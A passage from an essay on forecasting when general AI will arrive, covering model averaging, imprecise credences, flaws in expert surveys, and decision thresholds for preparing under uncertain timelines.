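Ord's first argument depends on how far the experts really are Anna's equals. One reader of the essay gave an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and thought that deferring to other experts shouldn't lengthen that timeline by much. That is reasonable if the reader has better evidence than the other experts, but the reader admitted that the arguments weren't clear-cut, and sceptics can claim better judgment just as easily.

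Other readers objected to Ord's definition of the milestone. He counts AI as transformative when it could take over the world, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader thought these might happen years apart and would have forecast each separately. Ord agreed that they might, but he knew of no more precise definition that would serve the same purpose. If he asked when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, the forecast would depend on how hard the last few jobs are, which hardly matters to someone planning for the change.

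People with equally broad timelines can also disagree widely about the chance of arrival by a given date. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years and his median is 2038, so he must give arrival by 2036 a somewhat less than even chance. Someone with the same interval and a median of 2080 could give it 15%. Both timelines are broad, so Anna can't use Ord's argument for breadth to choose between them.

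Nor does breadth keep a forecast still. Kokotajlo's was broad in March, and by November he and his colleagues had moved their dates earlier.

### Averaging over models

The philosopher Richard Chappell calls himself agnostic about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. To estimate it, he could start from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, infer from the apparent absence of aliens that civilizations tend to destroy themselves, defer to experts on each danger, or judge the arguments himself. He doesn't know which method is best, so he gives some weight to each.

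Chappell estimates the risk at about 1% this century and thinks anything from 0.1% to 5% is reasonable, though he admits that these numbers are basically made up. Unlike Ben's credal gap, his agnosticism produces a probability. He also argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on any one argument. He can imagine an objection that would lower his estimate to 0.1%, but not one that would defeat every approach at once.

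Anna can treat general AI by 2036 in the same way. Suppose she has three models. One extrapolates recent trends and gives 30%, one relies on the history of ambitious technologies and gives 8%, and one assumes that general AI needs a discovery nobody has made yet and gives 1%. If exactly one of them is right, her probability should be:

**P(general AI by 2036) = sum over the models of (credence that the model is right × probability it gives)**

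The weighted average depends on the weights chosen, and weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.3 × 30% + 0.4 × 8% + 0.3 × 1%, or 12.5%.

| Weight on the 30% model | Weight on the 8% model | Weight on the 1% model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 17.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 3.5% |

The 30% model supplies 9 of the 12.5 percentage points in Anna's average. If a sceptic persuades her that the lowest model should give 0.01% instead of 1%, the average falls by only 0.3 points. To bring the average below 2%, the sceptic has to get her weight on the 30% model down to about 3%, which means showing what is wrong with that model.

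This works against claimants too. Someone who wants Anna to say 50% can't get her there by adjusting the weights, because an average can't exceed the highest number in it. He has to bring a new model and persuade her to give it substantial weight.

Evidence can change the weights. Suppose the 30% model had given AI progress as fast as that of 2025 and 2026 a 60% chance, while the 8% model gave it 30% and the 1% model 10%. Multiplying each weight by the matching figure, and rescaling so that they add up to 1, gives new weights of about 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09. Anna's average rises from 12.5% to 19%. (This assumes that the 30%, 8% and 1% already allow for the progress. Otherwise she has to revise those as well.)

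The result also depends on the method of averaging. Some forecasters combine estimates using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low estimates more influence. With Anna's original weights, the result is 6.9%. This method may be a good way to pool the opinions of several people, but if the weights are her credences that each model is right, only the ordinary average follows the rules of probability.

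The choice of models and their weights remains a matter of judgment. If Anna splits the trend model into two versions and gives all four models equal weight, she favors an early date only because of how she divided the possibilities.

### Keeping a range

Anna may find that she can't defend weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 against slightly different ones. In the 1970s Isaac Levi argued that someone whose evidence permits several probabilities should suspend judgment among them and keep the whole set. Philosophers call such a set an imprecise credence.

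The philosopher James Joyce compares such a person's mind to a committee. Each member has an exact credence, and the person holds only the opinions on which all the members agree. The members of Anna's committee have credences from 1% to 30% that general AI will arrive by 2036. They all agree that this is less likely than not, and at least as likely as arrival by 2030. They disagree about whether the chance is above 10%, so Anna has no opinion on that.

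Joyce thinks exact credences often imply knowledge that nobody has. Suppose Anna knows nothing about how a coin is biased. If she spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias, she must treat each number of heads from 0 to 100 as equally likely in 100 tosses. She must then think that getting fewer than 17 heads (17/101) is slightly more likely than rolling a one with a fair die (1/6). Joyce doubts that knowing nothing about a coin can justify such a precise comparison.

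A similar test applies to general AI. If Anna's credence that general AI will arrive by 2036 is exactly 12.5%, she should find a prize for its arrival by then just as attractive as the same prize for drawing a red ball from a box in which 125 of 1,000 balls are red. Adding one red ball should then make her prefer the draw. Most people would still hesitate, which suggests that they don't have such an exact credence.

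Those who prefer single numbers reply that a number needn't hide how little Anna knows. Two people can both say 12.5%, one relying on a well-tested model and the other on three doubtful ones. New evidence will change the second person's estimate much more, and the weights on the three models show by how much. Joyce's coin is an answer to this reply, because the exact figure of 17/101 comes from exact weights on the possible biases. A defender of single numbers can accept the precision of 17/101 as a harmless by-product of a useful simplification.

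The ends of a range are hard to justify too. If 12.5% is too exact, so are 1% and 30%. The best reply is that errors at the ends tend to do less harm. Moving the top of Anna's range from 30% to 32% leaves nearly all of the committee's shared opinions unchanged.

### Bets, coins and learning

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued that people with imprecise credences could turn down free money. Suppose Anna, whose range is 1% to 30%, is offered two tickets, one right after the other, and knows from the start that both offers are coming. The first ticket costs $15 and pays $100 if general AI exists by 2036. The second costs $80 and pays $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so buying both costs $95 and returns $100.

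Taken alone, though, the first ticket is worth between $1 and $30 to her and the second between $70 and $99, so her range doesn't require her to buy either one. She may refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5 gain. As with the two 40-cent tickets offered to Ben, anyone with a single credence who cared only about expected winnings would buy at least one.

Defenders of ranges answer that Anna should consider the two offers together. Every member of her committee agrees that buying both is better than buying neither, so a sensible plan rules out refusing both. Elga anticipated this reply. Once Anna has refused the first ticket, she can no longer buy both, and he asks why she should then treat the second differently from the same ticket offered on its own. The defenders can say that she should keep to her plan, or that the fault lies in her rule for choosing and not in her range. The second answer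 is fair, but they still need a better rule for choosing with a range.

Roger White raised a different problem in the same year. Suppose an engineer knows whether her company's unreleased system passed a test, and Anna's credence that it passed ranges from 1% to 30%. The engineer paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Before the toss, Anna's credence in heads is exactly 50%.

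The coin lands with "passed" showing. It landed heads if and only if the system passed, so Anna's credence in heads must now equal her credence in a pass. It has widened from exactly 50% to 1–30%. If "failed" had come up, it would have widened to 70–99%. Philosophers call this dilation. Anna could foresee that looking at the coin would make her credence in heads less precise whichever side came up, and she might even pay not to look.

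Joyce accepts the result and denies that it is irrational. Before the toss, Anna knew a lot about the coin. What she sees ties the coin to the test, about which she knows little, so it is now harder for her to judge whether the coin landed heads. Someone with an exact credence of 10% in a pass would also have to change her credence in heads, from 50% to 10%. This explains why Anna's opinion becomes vaguer, though it is still odd that she might pay to avoid free information.

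A range can also make learning difficult. Each member of the committee updates by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio, which has this effect on Anna's range:

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | 1% becomes | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 56% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.8% |

Moderate evidence for general AI widens her range in percentage points, and only strong evidence brings the probabilities in it close together. She still learns, because both ends of the range move.

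Someone whose range of probabilities covers everything between 0 and 100% can't learn from any evidence short of proof. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises every probability in the range, but one that started at about 1 in 100,000 only reaches 1%, and those that started lower end up lower still. There is no limit to how low they can start, so the new range still covers everything between 0 and 100%. The same is true of a person who says that the chance of general AI by 2036 "could be anything", though they may think this is the most open-minded position available.

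One reply is that nobody should start at 1 in 100,000. If that credence needs defending as much as any other, Anna can leave it out until someone defends it. Some philosophers would also let her drop members that predicted the evidence very badly, although this goes beyond Bayes' theorem and requires a rule for how bad the prediction must be.

Both approaches have problems, but Anna can combine them. She can give 12.5% as her best estimate and add that reasonable changes in the weights would put it anywhere from about 4% to 20%. Other people then know her estimate and how firmly she holds it.

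### Whether the numbers mean anything

Some critics think the problem is worse than imprecision. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters can't estimate the probability of human extinction from AI from past cases, as insurers estimate risks, because no past case is similar enough. They also have no theory of AI like the one used to predict an asteroid's path. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a number makes a guess look more solid than it is. They add that nobody can check a forecaster's record on catastrophes that have never happened.

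The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can estimate how often a very large asteroid hits the Earth, but have no reliable way to estimate whether people could deflect one. A trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably show a tiny risk of extinction, but it would be little help in estimating the risk from more capable systems.

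The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks gives these critics some support. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median chance of 0.38%, while specialists gave it 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither materially changed the other's mind. The gap should have narrowed if both groups had been treating each other's arguments as evidence.

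Individual answers differed far more than the medians. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, even without the participants who answered zero, the fifth percentile for AI was about 1 in 80 million a year. Over the rest of the century that comes to roughly 1 in a million, about 30,000 times lower than the specialists' median, and a government can't do much with estimates that far apart.

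Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are easier to assess than forecasts of extinction, because there are trends to measure and related predictions come due every few months. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its standing panel partly to score such predictions, and by 2026 it could say that its median expert seemed to be underestimating progress. Nobody could yet make that kind of judgment about an extinction forecast for 2100. But someone who predicts next year's test scores well may still be badly wrong about 2036.

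In a 2024 essay, Scott Alexander defended stating probabilities as numbers. He argued that a numerical probability is a convenient way to say what one thinks and doesn't imply any particular amount of knowledge. People who avoid numbers usually use words instead, and a "slight chance" can mean 1% to one person and 20% to another.

Alexander is right that refusing to use numbers wouldn't make anyone's opinion more reliable. If Anna says 12% and Ben says 0.1%, they can see that they disagree and by how much, which they might miss if both said "unlikely". This supports using numbers to communicate, but Narayanan and Kapoor are asking whether a government should base its policy on them, and stating a guess clearly doesn't make it more reliable.

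### How the wording changes the answer

A number is also a poor guide to what people think if it depends on how the question is asked. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the forecast reached 50% in 2116. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (Bouchard, 2025) includes this 69-year difference among its examples.

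An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the date forecast for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. The difference between the two dates surprised the people who ran the survey. By comparison, researchers' timelines shortened by only about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, according to Forethought.

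AI Impacts' questions about risk have drawn criticism too. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited but declined after reading the questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. If many sceptics decline for that reason, the survey will overstate how worried the field is. The survey's leader complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. But better sampling wouldn't remove the gap between tasks and occupations.

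In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the figure was a forecast of what share of the panel would choose that description.

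The difference can be large, as titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose Clara gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance of calling it rapid if it isn't. Her probability that the panel will say "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

A predicted percentage of panelists is different again. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 30% chance that a volcano will erupt by 2050, and has to predict what share of volcanologists will say that it did. The share will be close to either 0 or 100%. Her best answer is 30% if the survey penalizes the square of her error, but 0% if it penalizes the size of her error. The Institute penalized the square, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one forecaster admitted misreading the question.

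The Institute corrected its report in December 2025. It defended asking about the panel, saying that nobody could otherwise score the answers in 2030. One of its researchers replied that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Those points are fair, but the Institute could, as titotal suggests, ask directly for the probability of rapid progress and add a question that it can score.

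Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. No scenario described a near standstill, so panelists may have taken this one as the least progress they could expect. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covered slower progress, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

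The same caution applies to the 80% chance the panel gave to general AI before 2100, because that question was also about what most of the panel will agree on. People already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is general AI, so the panel's future opinion could differ from the truth in either direction.

Critics of such surveys often mention a far larger effect, in which a change of wording altered the median answer by a factor of 750,000. It comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its tournament, and it concerns the chance of human extinction by 2100. The Institute asked 912 college graduates, who were neither experts nor superforecasters, for a percentage, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same group examples of other probabilities and then asked them to fill in a "1 in X" chance. Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

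The Institute changed both the format and the examples at once. The examples included a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president, and people may have answered with similar numbers. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Bouchard is right that nobody can know how much a wording matters without trying another one. The factor of 750,000 shows that most members of the public have no settled credence in human extinction, but not that forecasts of general AI by people who build models of it are wrong by anything like that much.

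### Stating a credence that others can use

If Anna wants others to be able to use her estimate, she has to define general AI, since replacing "tasks" with "occupations" in the definition can move the answer by decades. She also needs an unambiguous date, such as "by the end of 2036", because "in about ten years" could mean that she expects it then or that she thinks it may have happened by then. If she adds a range, she should say whether it covers dates or probabilities.

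She should also say how likely she thinks it is that general AI will never arrive. Otherwise readers can't tell whether her figures are conditional on its arrival, as the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 is.

Anna might therefore say: "By general AI I mean a system that can do nearly any office job as well as an experienced person, at no greater cost. I give it a 12% chance of existing by the end of 2036, or between 4% and 20% if I weight my models differently, and a 10% chance of never existing."

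She still hasn't said what would change her mind. She could name a sign, such as AI systems that complete month-long office projects without help by the end of 2028. Suppose she gives this a 25% chance and would raise her estimate from 12% to 27% if it happened. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 7% if it doesn't happen, because 0.25 × 27% + 0.75 × 7% = 12%. If she would stay at 12% even if the sign didn't appear, either the sign should hardly raise her estimate or her current 12% is too low.

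## When to act without settling the question

Anna gives general AI a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2036, and she knows other careful people say 2% or 30%. She may not need to work out who is right before deciding what to do. A probability estimate depends only on evidence about general AI, but a decision also depends on an action's downsides, its benefits, and how bad things would be without it. People who disagree about the probability can therefore still agree on what to do.

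### The threshold for preparing

Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for general AI by 2036. Preparing costs c. If general AI arrives and the government hasn't prepared, the country can expect a loss of L. Preparing would avert a fraction r of that loss. Let p be the probability that general AI arrives.

A government that doesn't prepare has an expected loss of pL. A government that prepares pays c whether or not general AI arrives, and still has an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. Preparing is better when c + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

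**p > c / (rL)**

If preparing costs $1 billion and averts a tenth of a $1,000 billion loss, the threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. If the same protection cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 10%.

| Credence in general AI by 2036 | Expected gain from preparing at $1 billion | Expected gain from preparing at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$0.9 billion | −$9.9 billion |
| 2% | $1 billion | −$8 billion |
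| 12% | $11 billion | $2 billion |
| 30% | $29 billion | $20 billion |

The 2% and 30% estimates differ by a factor of 15, but people who hold either one should buy the cheap plan. Their disagreement about timelines matters only at the higher price.

L is an average over everything that might happen if general AI arrives. Someone who expects general AI next year but thinks it will be harmless will estimate a very small L, and may reasonably refuse to prepare. Anyone who proposes a plan therefore has to defend c, r and L as well as p.

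The hardest of these values to defend is usually *r*. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) tries to put real figures into a calculation of this kind. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones's rough formula multiplies the effectiveness of spending (0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size), the risk of extinction (1%), and the value of a life (180 times a person's yearly consumption). By this formula, the United States should spend about 1.8% of its GDP on reducing the risk.

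In Jones's fuller model, the optimal spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. The model assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these figures, the first dollar is worth spending only if the risk of extinction is above about 0.24%. That risk is the probability that general AI arrives multiplied by the probability that it then kills everyone. Someone who puts the second probability at 5% would therefore need to put the probability of arrival within the decade at about 5% to justify spending the first dollar.

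Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones tried a wide range of values. The best level of spending averaged more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in some cases where the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

### Choosing with a range

Anna may prefer to keep a range of probabilities, like the committee whose members each have an exact credence. Suppose their credences now range from 2% to 30%. They all favor the plan if it costs $1 billion, so Anna should prepare. If it costs $10 billion, they disagree, and she needs a rule for choosing.

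At that price, her expected loss is between $28 billion and $280 billion if she prepares, and between $20 billion and $300 billion if she doesn't.

| Rule | How it works | Advice at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Choose the option whose highest expected loss is smallest | Prepare ($280 billion against $300 billion) |
| Best case | Choose the option whose lowest expected loss is smallest | Don't prepare ($20 billion against $28 billion) |
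| Smallest regret | Choose the option that could turn out worse than the alternative by the least | Prepare (at most $8 billion worse, against $20 billion) |
| Levi's rule | Choose any option that at least one member thinks best | Either |
| Maximality | Choose any option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it | Either |

Levi's rule and maximality differ when there are more than two options. Suppose Anna could also buy a smaller plan that costs $6 billion and averts 5% of the loss. No member thinks it best, so Levi's rule excludes it. But the member at 30% prefers it to doing nothing, and the member at 2% prefers it to the full plan, so maximality allows it.

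Under the worst-case rule, the most pessimistic member alone determines the decision. If someone with a credence of 90% joined the committee, Anna would have to pay up to $90 billion for the same plan. Levi's rule and maximality avoid this, but they often leave her without an answer.

The smallest-regret rule is a compromise that, with two options like these, amounts to using the midpoint of the range, which is 16% here. Someone who says that the chance "could be anything" from 0 to 100% would act as though it were 50% under this rule, and as though general AI were certain under the worst-case rule. Levi's rule and maximality would permit either doing nothing or preparing. Only the best-case rule requires doing nothing, and it is hard to see why anyone should plan only for the most convenient probability.

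### Chappell's basic argument

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, tries to justify action without a precise forecast. The argument is aimed at people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, and has four premises:

1. It is only a matter of time until humanity develops superintelligent AI. We can't be confident that this is more than a decade away, and should allow at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years.
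2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves gradually, people could slowly lose control over their future.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of this kind. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we might not survive is such a risk.

Chappell concludes that AI risk urgently warrants more research and precautions, and leaves open what form they should take.

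The AI researcher who disputed the burden of proof under this post rejected the first premise, arguing that the prior for any single decade is far below 1%. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to come in a decade when some experts think it could be close and AI has just surprised almost everyone.

The researcher answered that fast early progress in a field predicts little. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do, and no one built a general-purpose digital computer for another hundred years. Chappell thought people in the 1840s should still have considered rapid progress more likely than in an average decade, even if they were 99% sure they would soon hit an obstacle.

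He proposed imagining a list of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence arrives. He thought it would be incredible to deny that ours belongs on it. If each period were equally likely to be the one that produces superintelligence, ours would have a 1% chance. But someone who thinks many breakthroughs have to come first would give the early periods a much lower chance than the late ones, and nobody knows whether ours is early or late.

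The forecaster in the same discussion reached a similar figure more simply. The forecaster started with a 25% chance over the next hundred years, spread it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and divided that by five to allow for doubts about this decade, which left 0.5%. The forecaster considered that worth worrying about, while admitting that 25% might be far too high. A credence of 0.5% would justify paying anything less than $500 million for the protection described above, but not the planned $1 billion.

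A third commenter put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at 1 in 10 million. If superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving in that time, his estimate implies that its arrival would carry at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone within the ten years, which is a very confident claim about a technology nobody has seen. His reason was that no quantitative model he knew of gave a higher risk. But researchers would have trouble building a good model whether the risk was high or low, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that the risk is low. He agreed that some research and precautions made sense, but not that more were urgent.

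The researcher's other objections were to the fourth premise. One was that nobody can research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, or regulate it without banning AI research altogether. This amounts to claiming that r in the threshold is close to zero. Chappell replied only that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment.

The objection is too strong, because people can study a design before anyone builds it. After the AI researcher Yann LeCun published a plan for a new kind of AI in 2022, one reader wrote a detailed argument that it left a safety problem unsolved. Governments can also decide who must report accidents and who pays for them without knowing how the systems will work. Still, work on the wrong design may be useless, so r is probably lower than it would be for a familiar technology.

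The researcher also objected that AI safety already gets plenty of money from companies, governments and universities. If that money has paid for the best projects, r is lower for the next dollar. This is a good reason for a donor to give elsewhere, but not for society to spend nothing. The forecaster took roughly this view, and gave to animal welfare while thinking that society should spend something on the risk.

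A donor with better uses for the money should also apply a higher threshold. Suppose a dollar given to another cause does five dollars' worth of good. The $1 billion plan then has to avert an expected $5 billion to do as much good, so its threshold rises from 1% to 5%. A donor with a credence of 2% would have to turn the plan down.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics sometimes say that arguments like Chappell's are a form of Pascal's mugging. In this thought experiment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped popularize, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You are almost certain he's lying. But however small a probability you give to his story, he can name a reward big enough to make the expected gain larger than what is in your wallet. In the formula above, the threshold falls towards zero as L grows, so anyone who can describe a large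 enough L can use the formula to justify acting.

Most people agree that you should keep your wallet, though philosophers disagree about why. One proposal is that your credence should fall as the promise grows, because a liar can promise ten times as much just as easily. Another is to ignore probabilities below some very low limit.

The comparison doesn't fit a chance of 1%, or even 0.5%. Owners insure their houses even though a house typically has less than a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. The case for the $1 billion plan also didn't depend on astronomical stakes, since the loss was only a thousand times the cost.

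Bouchard raised a related problem under Chappell's post, asking whether we should give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, given that more than a billion people believe in it, including many scientists and philosophers, and the stakes are enormous if they are right. The forecaster answered that supernatural claims conflict with scientific knowledge, while general AI breaks no known law of physics. That is a good reason to treat the two claims differently, but it doesn't show that general AI will arrive soon.

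A tiny probability isn't enough to make an argument a Pascal's mugging. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, notes that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens our species. Airlines can estimate such a small risk because they have tens of millions of flights a year to count. General AI has no comparable record, so nobody can tell a 1 in 10 million risk from a 1 in a billion risk.

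With 8 billion people alive, the commenter's 1 in 10 million risk of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. If preventing each death is worth $10 million, removing the risk completely would be worth $8 billion, which is a large sum but not an absurd one. If an advocate also counts 10 million billion people who might live in the future, the expected deaths rise to a billion. The case for spending almost any amount then rests on multiplying a probability by a population when nobody can check either number.

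The comparison to Pascal's mugging starts to fit forecasts about general AI somewhere below a probability of one in a million, though there's no exact line. The forecasts that put the probability of arrival between 2% and 30% are all far above that.

### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. The weak form is only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for delaying sensible precautions, which the formula above already implies. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever would create the risk. In *Taking AI risks seriously*, iamgrootel applies the strong form to AI, so that the person who raises the alarm need only show that the danger is plausible, while the other side must prove safety.

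Price defends unequal burdens of proof on the ground that some errors do more harm than others. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one is much worse. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that the seals in its booster rockets might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, the engineers' managers overrode the warning, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

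It was right to expect NASA to show that the launch was safe, since waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm. But the engineers' warning counted as evidence because they knew the seals. The harm a failure would do made it more important to listen to them, but it didn't make a failure more likely.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a regulator refuses to approve a new drug until its maker proves it safe. Some patients may die waiting for it, so the refusal also creates a risk that nobody has proved acceptable. Likewise, building AI might kill people, but stopping might leave them to die of diseases that it would have helped to cure. Jones has found that quite large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also lowers ordinary mortality.

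Sunstein's objection rules out the strong precautionary principle as a general rule, but it doesn't rule out every unequal burden of proof. If a one-year delay would do relatively little harm and a mistake could be irreversible, it is reasonable to require the company to prove its case first. But whoever demands the delay must also prove their case if it would lead to millions of deaths. The principle doesn't remove the need to estimate the harm from both the delay and a mistake.

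### Preparing for something that doesn't come

If the government buys the $1 billion plan at a credence of 2%, there's a 98% chance that general AI won't arrive by 2036 and that people will say the government wasted the money. That wouldn't show that the decision was wrong, just as a house not burning down doesn't show that the owner was wrong to insure it.

But c should also include possible harms that don't appear in the budget. A student who drops out to work on AI safety may find it hard to go back. Rules that slow down AI may also delay useful products. If general AI doesn't arrive by the date that advocates stressed, people may ignore their next warning, even if the advocates only claimed a 10% chance.

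The International AI Safety Report, which the AI researcher quoted in the discussion, describes an "evidence dilemma". Acting early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The researcher complained that such language creates a sense of urgency without the facts to support it. That complaint is fair if the dilemma is meant to show that the danger is near, but the dilemma shows only that acting early and waiting both carry risks.

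Choosing measures that are useful anyway reduces the cost of a false alarm. If preparing brings a benefit b whether or not general AI arrives, the threshold becomes (c − b) / (rL). Suppose the $10 billion plan mostly protects hospitals and power stations from hackers, which is worth $6 billion regardless. Its threshold falls from 10% to 4%, and many people who would have rejected it can now support it.

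### Waiting until it is close

A sceptic might accept all this but propose that, if preparing takes seven years, we start when general AI is seven years away. One of Bouchard's critics called this a terrible way to plan, because we won't know how long we need, or how long we have, until it's too late.

Suppose Anna thinks preparations will take 3, 6 or 12 years, and that general AI will arrive in 5, 10, 20 or 40 years. She considers all 12 combinations equally likely. If she starts now, general AI will arrive before the preparations are finished in 3 of the 12, so she has a 25% chance of being late.

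On average, preparing takes 7 years and general AI is almost 19 years away. If she waits the difference of nearly 12 years before she starts preparing, she will be late in 7 of the 12 combinations, or 58%. In six of those seven, general AI arrives before she has started.

Watching for signs may not help Anna any more than it would help Ben with his retraining. If the signs came only two years ahead, she could not finish even her shortest preparations in time.

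Bouchard replied to the critic that how far ahead to prepare is a separate question from when general AI will arrive. If preparing takes 50 years, we should start now even if general AI is 50 years away. Bouchard also doubted that anyone could defend a particular course of action without knowing which approach will lead to general AI. That is a good reason to put off work that depends on the design, but not to put off training people and setting up institutions, which take years whatever the design turns out to be.

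### Planning for early arrival

Some people go further and plan mainly for an early arrival, even if they think a late one is more likely, because they argue that their work would matter more if general AI came early. Anna gives arrival by 2036 a 12% chance. For her, work aimed at early arrival is the better choice only if it would do more than 7.3 times (88/12) as much good in that case as other work would do if general AI came later. For someone who gives early arrival a 30% chance, the threshold is 2.3 times.

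Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines whether work on AI's dangers makes more difference if AI arrives soon. If AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, few people will have worked on the dangers, and the risk of AI seizing power is probably higher, so each person can make more difference. But if this happens in 2035, people will have had eight more years to learn and to gather money and staff. The effective altruism community, which pays for much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would grow to between two and six times its size over those eight years.

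The value of reducing the risk of an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. By Forethought's two estimates, that future would be about 30% or 50% more valuable if AI automates AI research in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because a sudden change makes it easier for a few people to seize control. In the 2027 case, someone would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much to do the same amount of good.

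Forethought concludes that experienced researchers who can start at once probably do the most good by preparing for early arrival, while people who give money should plan for arrival closer to 2035. For work on improving the future in other ways, it tentatively favors planning for arrival around 2045. Forethought says a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed the ranking of the dates.

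Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives another reason to prepare for early arrival first. It's easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse. Someone can spend two years on urgent work and then turn to slower projects if progress stalls. But Delaney also notes reasons to plan for later arrival. Some projects, such as building a community, take many years and can't be rushed at the end, and many people in the field are young and will have more influence if general AI comes later.
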